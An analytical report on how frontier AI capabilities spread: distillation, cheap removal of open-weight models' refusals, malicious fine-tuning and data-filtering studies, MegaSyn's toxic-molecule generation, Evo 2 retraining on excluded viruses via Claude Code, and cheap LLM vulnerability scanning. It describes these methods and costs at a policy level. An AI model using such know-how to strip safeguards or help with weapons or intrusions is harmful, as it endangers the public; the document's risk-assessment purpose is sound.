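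The second view fits the technical evidence better. Anthropic's figures make it likely that copying happened on a large scale, but a several-fold saving is too small to explain the roughly elevenfold difference in training compute between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without answers from American models, but only the Chinese developers could publish the results. Both sides also have an interest in the answer, since Anthropic uses its findings to argue for restricting chip exports and Chinese developers would rather have credit for their own work.

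### What copied answers don't teach

Millidge and Lambert both argue that distillation matters less than it did, because more of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the student model learns from its own attempts at problems, and generating these attempts takes most of the compute. Training on copied answers first can help the student succeed at some problems, which it must do before reinforcement learning can strengthen what worked. But copied answers aren't essential even for this. DeepSeek trained an early reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without first giving it examples of reasoning, although this was less efficient.

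In theory, copies should do worst on long tasks. A student trained on a teacher's successful work sees few of the mistakes it will make itself, so it gets little practice recovering from them. If it makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps, it will finish a 32-step task 72% of the time but a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. Developers can reduce this problem with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher grades every token the student writes. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek did this for its V4 model. The teachers were specialist versions of DeepSeek's own model, so DeepSeek did not need an outside company's cooperation.

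There is little direct evidence that copies fail on long or unfamiliar tasks. Kimi K3 failed to achieve arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation other than the task's length or unfamiliarity. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming and very little on building attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' filters, so they measured skills that paying customers could hardly access or copy.

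This explanation is plausible, but it depends on Moonshot having relied heavily on Claude, which is disputed. Kimi K3 may simply have been trained less on hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was trained on it, came much closer to the American models on Z.ai's own tests. Filters on a closed model may therefore keep a dangerous skill out of copies for a while, but they can't stop a competent developer from training a model on that skill directly.

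Filters are a bigger obstacle for a small group that wants to copy one dangerous skill and can't afford reinforcement learning on that scale. It needs the answers that closed developers try hardest to withhold. It could get them from a teacher model with weaker safeguards, but then it might as well use that model directly. Distillation would mainly help such a group put the skill into a smaller model that is cheaper to run or easier to hide.

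### Dependence on a teacher

Distillation makes it cheaper to reproduce a capability that some model already has. It reduces the cost of creating that capability in the first place much less, because somebody has to build the teacher model. A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher if its developer adds better data and more practice. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from Opus, but Anthropic had paid for both models.

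The leaders could slow followers down by keeping their best models to themselves or to selected customers, but they would lose sales. They can also ban suspicious accounts, and the American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. The Next Web points out that customers wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it. Lambert doubts that any of this can fully stop copying and thinks restricting chips would have far more effect. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cutoff would be a temporary setback and would most hurt independent developers that lack the large technology companies' own data.

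Open-weight models make a cutoff even harder. Anyone who has a model's weights can generate unlimited answers, read its reasoning and calculate its full probabilities, so outsiders can use even the classic form of distillation. American developers already learn from Chinese models this way. Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently, then began fine-tuning it on answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

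## How cheaply can the safeguards of an open-weight model be removed?

A developer who copies a frontier model by distillation still has to train a model, but someone who downloads an open-weight model only has to get past its safeguards. Most of those, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, run on the developer's servers and don't come with the download. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

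The developer also can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models it released that August, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month.

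People can bypass the safeguards of closed models too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can repair their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that people can study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones.

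Trained refusals come with the weights, but they are weak because safety training is short compared with pretraining and mostly affects when the model uses its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities without changing them. More fine-tuning can remove the wrapper. Researchers have tried to make it more resistant, but others have consistently defeated these efforts with at most a few hundred steps of further training, each a single adjustment of the weights.

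### The price of removing refusals

The best-known cost figures are several years old. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the main studies. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with under $200 of computing, and the model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. Yang and colleagues undid similar training with roughly a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so some users will weaken them by accident.

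Those models knew far less than current ones, but price doesn't seem to have become an obstacle since. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable their safeguards. Many are free to download, so most users would not have to pay even the $200.

In a 2026 pilot, Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that studies how terrorists use technology, tested how 27 models responded to requests for help with terrorism. It graded nearly 2,500 answers, and 23 of the models were open-weight. The models refused 57% of the requests outright and answered another 15% in full after giving a warning. Two of the models were copies deliberately stripped of their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

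These figures measure how often a model complies, and a stripped model that always complies may still give bad advice. The pilot also suggests that many people wouldn't need a stripped model. When the person asking claimed to be a researcher instead of openly planning harm, compliance with otherwise identical requests rose from 17% to 42%. The requests included no follow-up questions, so a persistent user would probably have got more help.

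Removing refusals has made some models score worse or behave differently in other ways, and the results are less predictable for the largest models. But people have removed refusals from large open-weight models within days of their release, and somebody has removed them from Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. When Moonshot published the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026, nobody outside the company had shown whether its refusals were harder to remove.

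The size of such a model is also a modest obstacle. At two bytes per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes and would fill the memory of about 70 H100 chips. Renting that many would cost $105 to $210 an hour at the prices Denain and Wu assume, and a compressed copy would need fewer chips. The model is too large for a home computer, but a small company could afford to run it, and so could someone who wanted to sell access to a copy with its safeguards removed.

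Some leading open-weight models have few refusals to remove. SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (work that can serve medicine or weapons), and the unmodified model refused none of them, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

### Adding an ability the model lacks

Removing a model's refusals only gives access to what it can already do. An attacker might also want to train the model further to make it better at something dangerous. OpenAI tried both on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing and use OpenAI's best training methods, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

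The researchers easily removed the model's refusals. The resulting version refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on general tests such as graduate-level science questions. The researchers then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on expert questions, on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and on searching the web. For hacking, they trained it on 264 exercises from security competitions.

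The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. It did about as well as o3 on a set of outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio.

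The hacking scores hardly changed. The model had never refused the hacking tests, so refusals had not been holding it back. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. It could not complete any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably give away an attacker on a live network.

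According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the maliciously trained gpt-oss-120b did not reach OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry or in cyber. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level in both areas. The group's conclusion contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The study supports the idea that a model's original training largely determines how dangerous a well-funded attacker can make it. That is reassuring about a model that starts well below the danger level, but less so about one that starts above it, because the attacker then only has to remove the safeguards, which is cheap. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since August 2025. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could take open-weight models to High or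 Critical without any single release looking like a big jump.

The researchers may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training sets were fairly small and the software around the model was simple. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, and the researchers never tried putting those documents back. Still, few developers have published anything as thorough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of assessing the worst case for any open-weight model.

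### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer can try to make sure the model has no dangerous abilities. Doing this after training would be convenient, because the developer could first test what the model can do. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a search for a method that could remove an ability from a trained model, prevent attackers from restoring it, and preserve related useful skills. The experiments used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, such as recalling particular facts and running code. None of the methods met all the requirements.

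The main alternative is to leave the knowledge out of the training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on dual-use biology. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

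They measured the results with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. A model can score 46% on this set by always picking the longest answer, so they kept only questions that other models could not guess from the answers alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

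The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The difference was even clearer when the retraining text was harmless. A few rounds of training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those other methods, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

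But filtering does not protect against a user who supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well when given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic, stopped models from using such passages. No defence, alone or in combination, withstood both retraining and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage may not gain much from the model anyway. That is a fair point about single facts, but it applies less to a model that can combine a hundred papers.

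The questions also test factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. The models were small by current standards and had not been trained as assistants or agents.

### Filtering that failed

OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss was milder and had no visible effect. OpenAI filtered out hazardous documents and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way, and found that the two did about equally well on biology.

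Filtering also did poorly in Evo 2, a model built for biology that predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text. Its developers excluded from its training data the viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests of whether a 7-billion-parameter version could learn the excluded material.

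After brief retraining on related viruses, the model predicted the sequence of a species absent from its training data about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. This is unsurprising, because species in the same genus have similar genomes. The model predicted more distant relatives much less well. For one genus absent from the training data, 1,000 steps of retraining reduced the model's uncertainty by about 20%, but it still predicted harmless DNA much better. For another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

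Wei and colleagues also tested whether Evo 2 could predict how mutations affect a virus. They compared its predictions with laboratory measurements using a rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Retraining raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, which greatly narrowed the gap to a model trained on unfiltered data. Some of the missing knowledge seemed to be present in Evo 2's internal calculations even before retraining.

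A correlation of 0.164 is weak, and predicting a sequence is far short of designing a working virus. Wei and colleagues conclude that filtering is not enough by itself, but not that it is useless. Casper and colleagues see a pattern in the mixed results, in which the effect of filtering seems to last when it removes a whole field of science and to fail when it removes a narrow topic but leaves closely related ones in the data.

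### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On this account, hacking should be especially hard to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Moonshot AI published the best available test in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this extra training went on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among those the model practised. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming.

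Moonshot measured the result on its own test, which covers recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts at running code of its choice on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
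| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. By Moonshot's figures, the released model still scores within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. A model that good at programming can apparently work out a good deal of hacking without being trained on it. The cuts also came late, since Moonshot started from the existing Kimi K3 and presumably left its original pretraining unchanged. Filtering from the start might limit hacking ability more, but it could also make the model worse at programming.

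Moonshot's stated aim was to keep open weights from pushing the limits of hacking ability, which is more modest than making the model harmless. It says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By that standard 81% may be acceptable, but meeting the standard does little to protect a company whose software has one of those flaws.

### How much retraining filtered models have withstood

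"Tamper-resistant" can sound stronger than the experiments justify. Converting the published chip-hours into money, at the chip prices Denain and Wu assume, shows how small the attacks were:

| Filtered model | Retraining | Approximate computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 0.72 chip-hours | $1–2 | Predicted an unseen virus species as well as harmless DNA |
| Evo 2 | 28.9 chip-hours | $43–87 | Came much closer to an unfiltered model at predicting the effects of mutations |
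| O'Brien and colleagues' language models | 34 chip-hours | $51–102 | Substantially resisted relearning the missing biology |

The attack on the language models used a slightly newer chip than the one priced here, so it probably cost a little more. Even so, the best result for filtering is resistance to roughly $100 of computing. The attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined had a budget at least 10,000 times as large. None of these studies tested a filtered model against a budget close to that, and Moonshot published no retraining test for K3.1 Pro.

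An attacker can also train a new model with the dangerous material left in, so the cost of doing that sets an upper limit on how much any such protection can be worth. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models, training would take about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, or between $27,000 and $130,000 at the same chip prices. For a model like Kimi K2.5, it would cost millions of dollars and require the necessary expertise. Filtering could therefore in principle protect a large model much better than a small one, although the limit falls every year as training gets cheaper.

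Whether large models get that extra protection is an open question. Casper and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each document, so they may need stricter filtering. They add that a capable enough model might acquire a dangerous ability by combining information from documents that every filter would pass as harmless.

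## Can a small or specialised model be dangerous by itself?

Refusals and filters mostly matter for large general-purpose models, but many AI models are small or specialised. Some chemistry models only handle molecules, some biology models are trained only on DNA or proteins, and some language models run on a single graphics card. If such a model could help cause a catastrophe, rules aimed at the biggest developers would not cover it. The best-known attempts to show that small or specialised models could be this dangerous come from drug discovery, genome design and software security.

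### A drug-discovery model run in reverse

In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the small American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak at a conference about how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's researchers had never considered this. In 2022 they published the work that followed, which the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, presents in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

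The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules. Other models predict how each molecule would act in the body, and the predictions are combined into a score. Normally a useful effect raises the score and toxicity lowers it. For the conference, the researchers made toxicity raise the score and steered the program toward compounds like the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included VX and other known chemical weapons, which surprised the researchers because the training data had not included these nerve agents. The program also produced new molecules that the models predicted would be more toxic than publicly known agents.

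None of this took much computing. The researchers based MegaSyn on software similar to free open-source tools, trained it on a public database of mostly drug-like molecules, and ran it on an in-house server. Even eight H100 chips, which were not yet on sale, could have performed only about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in six hours at peak speed. That figure excludes MegaSyn's own training and is roughly a three-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

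But nobody made the new molecules or tested their toxicity. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model and how many candidates result, but not that those candidates are poisonous. An attacker would still have to make one, keep it stable and handle it safely. Margaret Kosal, a chemist who studies weapons policy, says in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* that this is difficult for known chemicals and harder for new ones, whose properties nobody has studied. Even T2's chemist, who had patents to work from, needed many trial batches.

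An attacker would probably do better with a traditional chemical agent. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues point out in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022) that chemists already know how to make these agents and have published some of the methods. Most of these researchers work at Spiez Laboratory, and one co-wrote the MegaSyn paper, so they had no obvious reason to downplay the danger.

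Medicines face the same obstacles. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* argues that problems such as stability, raw materials and manufacturing partly explain why AI has not yet produced miracle drugs. If a promising design were enough, drug companies would have been the first to benefit. MegaSyn shows that a small company can do the design step in an afternoon, but a lack of designs was not what held back chemical weapons, as VX has existed since the 1950s.

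### Models that design proteins and genomes

Biological design models do for proteins and DNA roughly what MegaSyn does for small molecules, and some are cheap to train. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 essay by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organization GovAI, estimates that training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, would cost about $1 million at 2021 cloud prices and perhaps as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Three graduate students at MIT took four months to build Boltz-1, which matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3.

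Evo 2, the DNA model, is much bigger. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, each counted as a token. By the usual rule of thumb, training took 6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 9.3 × 10¹² = 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 took more than 200 times as much. At the chip prices and efficiencies that Denain and Wu assume, the Evo 2 run would cost between $3 million and $13 million, which a well-funded research institute could afford. Training compute for leading biological models is growing two- to fourfold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier language models, so the gap is widening.

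Data can cost far more than computing. AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that took scientists decades and about $12 billion to build, 12,000 times the estimated cost of the training run. Three students can build a model like Boltz-1 because others have already paid for the data. Righetti and colleagues suspect, but are uncertain, that a shortage of data on dangerous pathogens now limits harmful uses more than computing does. They want governments to control access to the most worrying new datasets.

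Laboratory tests have confirmed that these models can design working viral genomes. In 2025, King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. However, the researchers started from a very small, thoroughly studied virus and gave the models extra training on its relatives, and they still needed laboratory tests to find out which designs worked.

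Evo 2 is much weaker at predicting what mutations do in the kinds of virus its developers left out of its training, even after Wei and colleagues retrained it. Righetti and colleagues say that other public models beat a retrained Evo 2 on some of the tasks that matter for misuse, so we can't judge the whole field by Evo 2's weakness. Still, the laboratory evidence covers only the design of a harmless bacteriophage, which is very different from predicting how a human virus will behave.

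### Coding agents that operate specialised tools

Biosecurity researchers used to distinguish between the risk that language models might help novices by explaining existing knowledge and the risk that biological models might help experts design something worse than nature has produced. Righetti and colleagues argue that coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, blur this distinction. An agent can operate a design tool for someone who doesn't know how, or help an expert try many more designs. It can also modify the tool or help build a new one.

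Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, had Anthropic's Claude Code retrain Evo 2 on viruses that its developers had excluded from the training data. This took a weekend and about $760, while an expert had earlier spent several weeks on similar work. Claude Code never refused.

The comparison overstates the agent's ability, because other researchers had published useful training code in the meantime. An AI engineer is also not a typical novice. The retrained model's improvement on viruses outside its new training data was not statistically significant, and Righetti and colleagues think the model adds little danger today. But they showed that someone who knows nothing about biology can now work on a biological model if a strong general model does most of the technical work.

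A specialised model can be cheap to train and still depend on frontier models, because many of the people who might misuse it would need a large model to run it for them. This gives the makers of large models a chance to intervene, for example by testing whether their agents help with dangerous biological work and limiting such help to verified users. That chance may be brief, because capable open-weight coding agents appear within months of closed ones.

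### AISLE's test of the Mythos flaws

Software is a better test of small models because anyone can check a reported flaw by running the program. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, gave access only to selected organizations, and described some of the flaws it had found in widely used software. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, then gave the code containing two of these flaws to eight cheaper models. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system.

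Fort concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The FreeBSD flaw is a common type. The program set aside a fixed amount of memory for part of an incoming message and copied it in without checking that it would fit. The other flaw, in OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and is much subtler. It depends on how the program compares numbers that start again from zero after reaching their maximum. Fort graded the answers on this one, and later checked whether models recognized that the FreeBSD code was safe after its repair:

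| Model | Active parameters | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Runs that recognized the repaired FreeBSD code as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | A+ | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | not given | A− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | undisclosed | C+ | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 billion | C | 0 of 3 |
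| Codestral 2508 | not given | D | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | F | 2 of 3 |

gpt-oss-120b explained the whole chain of errors in OpenBSD and proposed essentially the repair that OpenBSD made. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the faulty OpenBSD code robust. Fort describes the models as small, cheap and open-weight, but this fits only some of them. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, Kimi K2 has about a trillion, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is closed. The two gpt-oss models really are small.

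All of these models had a much easier task than Mythos. Fort showed them the one relevant function with some background, and in the OpenBSD test suggested that they consider numbers wrapping around. Fort accepts that the results are an upper limit on how well these models would do if they searched on their own.

The last column of the table shows an equally serious problem. Fort added that test after an outsider, Chase Brower, noticed that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired code. Of the seven models tested, only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. A model that calls all code vulnerable would also have found the FreeBSD flaw, so the eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

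None of the models built a working attack. Fort asked them how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw and received some plausible ideas, but never tested them. None of their answers included the method Mythos had used to get around a limit on the size of the attack. AISLE says it does not claim to have matched Mythos at creating attacks.

### Searching whole files and whole systems

Two groups soon tested models with less help. Semgrep, another company that sells tools for finding software flaws, gave five models the entire file and asked each one eight times to find the vulnerability. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports no fully correct answer for either flaw. GPT-5.4 did best on FreeBSD, with two partly correct answers in eight attempts.

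The models did far better when Semgrep showed them only the faulty function. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then found the FreeBSD flaw every time, and Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep counts as open-source, found it in seven of eight attempts. Narrowing the search helped more than switching from Qwen to a leading closed model.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested whether three models could find six flaws linked to Mythos. They gave each model the right file, tools for reading it and three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the target in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none, although Kimi K2 suggested more candidates than either of the others. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. The Claude result is hard to interpret because the paper calls the model Opus 4.7 but lists the identifier of Opus 4, which is from May 2025.

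In *System Over Model*, Fort answers the complaint about isolated code by scanning every file in a codebase. A simple program sends each file separately to a cheap model, which writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws and then reviews its own findings several times. Fort ran the program on the kernel of the FreeBSD operating system, using OpenAI's small closed model GPT-5.4-nano. Scanning the kernel's roughly 35,000 files took ten hours. The scan and all the other tests that weekend cost under $100 in total.

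Hundreds of reports remained after the model's own review. AISLE checked the top 30 or 40 using coding assistants and found several real flaws, including a memory error about 26 years old. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed another. This is good evidence that a cheap model can find unknown flaws without anyone telling it where to look.

The evidence on the flaw from the Mythos announcement is weaker. When Fort's scanner was given only the file containing the flaw, it found the flaw in three out of three runs with gpt-oss-120b and two out of three with gpt-oss-20b. Fort argues that scanning any larger directory would give the same result, because the scanner treats every file separately. It probably would, but even a 1% false alarm rate across 35,000 files would add 350 false reports to the real one. Fort also tried the scanner on 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's own product had found, and it reliably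 detected only a handful.

An outside researcher's rerun suggests that false alarms are the bigger problem. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the flaw. The first run with Gemma 4 31B missed the flaw and produced 30 reports, only one of which described a real defect. But when clearbluejar scanned the faulty file another 17 times, Gemma found the flaw every time. Having the same model check whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw cut the 30 reports to five. All this cost about $12.

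In July, AISLE followed up with a larger test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), which asked ten inexpensive models to find 95 flaws that AISLE's system had already discovered in real software. Each model made four passes. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 luna, found 65, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found 62. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code but only 31% of those in C, the language of most operating systems and much encryption software. The cheap models therefore did worst on the kind of code where a flaw could do the most damage. The models were told which files to examine, and the test did not measure false alarms.

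Other results are mixed. Vidoc Security reproduced the FreeBSD flaw with two publicly available but large models, and only one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, also found the OpenBSD flaw. *Code-Augur* (2026) reports that a research system running on the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro spent $1.39 to find a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had reported first. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranks Mythos 15th of 17 at finding one class of flaw, behind an open-weight model. However, Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method and ran it in a product set up to look for many kinds of flaw at once.

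### Which steps need a strong model

A good system built around a weak model can make up for much of its weakness at finding software flaws. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) measured this on real software whose flaws were not public, so the models were less likely to be remembering answers. It compared a bare request to look for vulnerabilities with detailed instructions plus a map of how the program's parts connect. The extra help raised the yield of flaws, weighted by severity, by 86% for Gemma 4 31B and by only 2% for GPT-5.5. Building such a system takes security expertise but very little compute, so a small company could do it.

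Small models have more trouble exploiting a flaw than identifying it. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, tested 12 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, each running on a single graphics card. The models received descriptions of ten known flaws and had to produce an input that crashed the faulty program but not the repaired one. In almost every run the researchers examined, including failed ones, the model named the right function and the right cause. Even the version with 4 billion parameters solved most of the six easier tasks, but solving the harder ones took a model with 27 billion. Crashing a program also falls far short of taking control of a computer.

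The results so far suggest roughly how much model each step needs:

| Step | Smallest models that managed it in the tests described here | Help they had, or errors they made |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing toxic molecules | MegaSyn, on one server | Nobody tested the new molecules |
| Designing a simple virus that infects bacteria | Evo models | About 19 in 20 designs failed |
| Spotting a simple flaw in isolated code | gpt-oss-20b | It also flagged the repaired code |
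| Crashing a program that has a known flaw | Qwen with 4 billion parameters, or 27 billion for harder cases | They had a description of the flaw |
| Running an attacker's code on the target | Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | They had the source code and a hint |
| Taking over a hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra | Nobody was defending the network |

Small models do best when mistakes have few consequences and answers are easy to check. If a model finds a flaw in one attempt out of three, five attempts give it an 87% chance of finding it at least once. An attacker can then test each reported flaw on a private copy of the program. On a live network, where failures can set off alarms and errors add up, a stronger model has a much bigger advantage. In chemistry and biology, checking an answer means laboratory work, which limits the value of generating thousands of designs.

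Results are changing fastest for the step of running an attacker's code on the target. None of the models in Fort's April test built a working attack, and in July Kimi K3 never reached this step on ExploitBench. By October, both open-weight models in that row of the table succeeded on more than 80% of Moonshot's tasks, although those tasks may be easier. Kimi K3.1 Pro is enormous, but Flash is DeepSeek's cheaper line of models. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token, according to Simecek and colleagues. If V4.1-Flash is about the same size, a small company could run it on about eight H100 chips.

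## What does an attacker need besides the model?

Anyone can download Kimi K3 for free, but running it takes a server with enough memory to hold it. Moonshot published the model's 2.8 trillion parameters in a compressed format that uses about half a byte per parameter instead of the usual two. The files total 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron, a company that rents out computing.

### A server for Kimi K3

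K3 uses only a small part of its weights for each token, but all of them have to be in the chips' fast memory. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which fit in one server, have 2,304 gigabytes in total. Once the weights are loaded, about 740 gigabytes are left for the text the model is working on. Eight of the slightly older B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes, about 25 too few to hold the weights.

Cyfuture Cloud's *Expected NVIDIA B300 GPU Price and Server Cost in 2026* estimates that an eight-chip B300 server costs $400,000 to $500,000 or more to buy. Renting one is far cheaper for a short job. *B300 Rental Cost in 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a market median of $66.48 an hour in August 2026, and Thunder Compute lists Amazon's price as $142.42. Older chips also work, though they aren't on the recommended hardware list. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100 chips for $64 an hour. All these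 figures come from companies that sell computing, but they agree fairly well.

| Way of renting hardware for Kimi K3 | Per hour | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| Eight B300 chips, market median | $66.48 | about $11,200 |
| Eight B300 chips, Amazon | $142.42 | about $23,900 |
| 32 H100 chips, Hyperstack | $64.00 | about $10,800 |

The Chinese blogger 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates a much higher hardware cost of about 17 million yuan (over $2 million) in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*. The estimate follows official advice to use at least 64 chips, which makes sense for a company with many customers, but one attacker can manage with eight.

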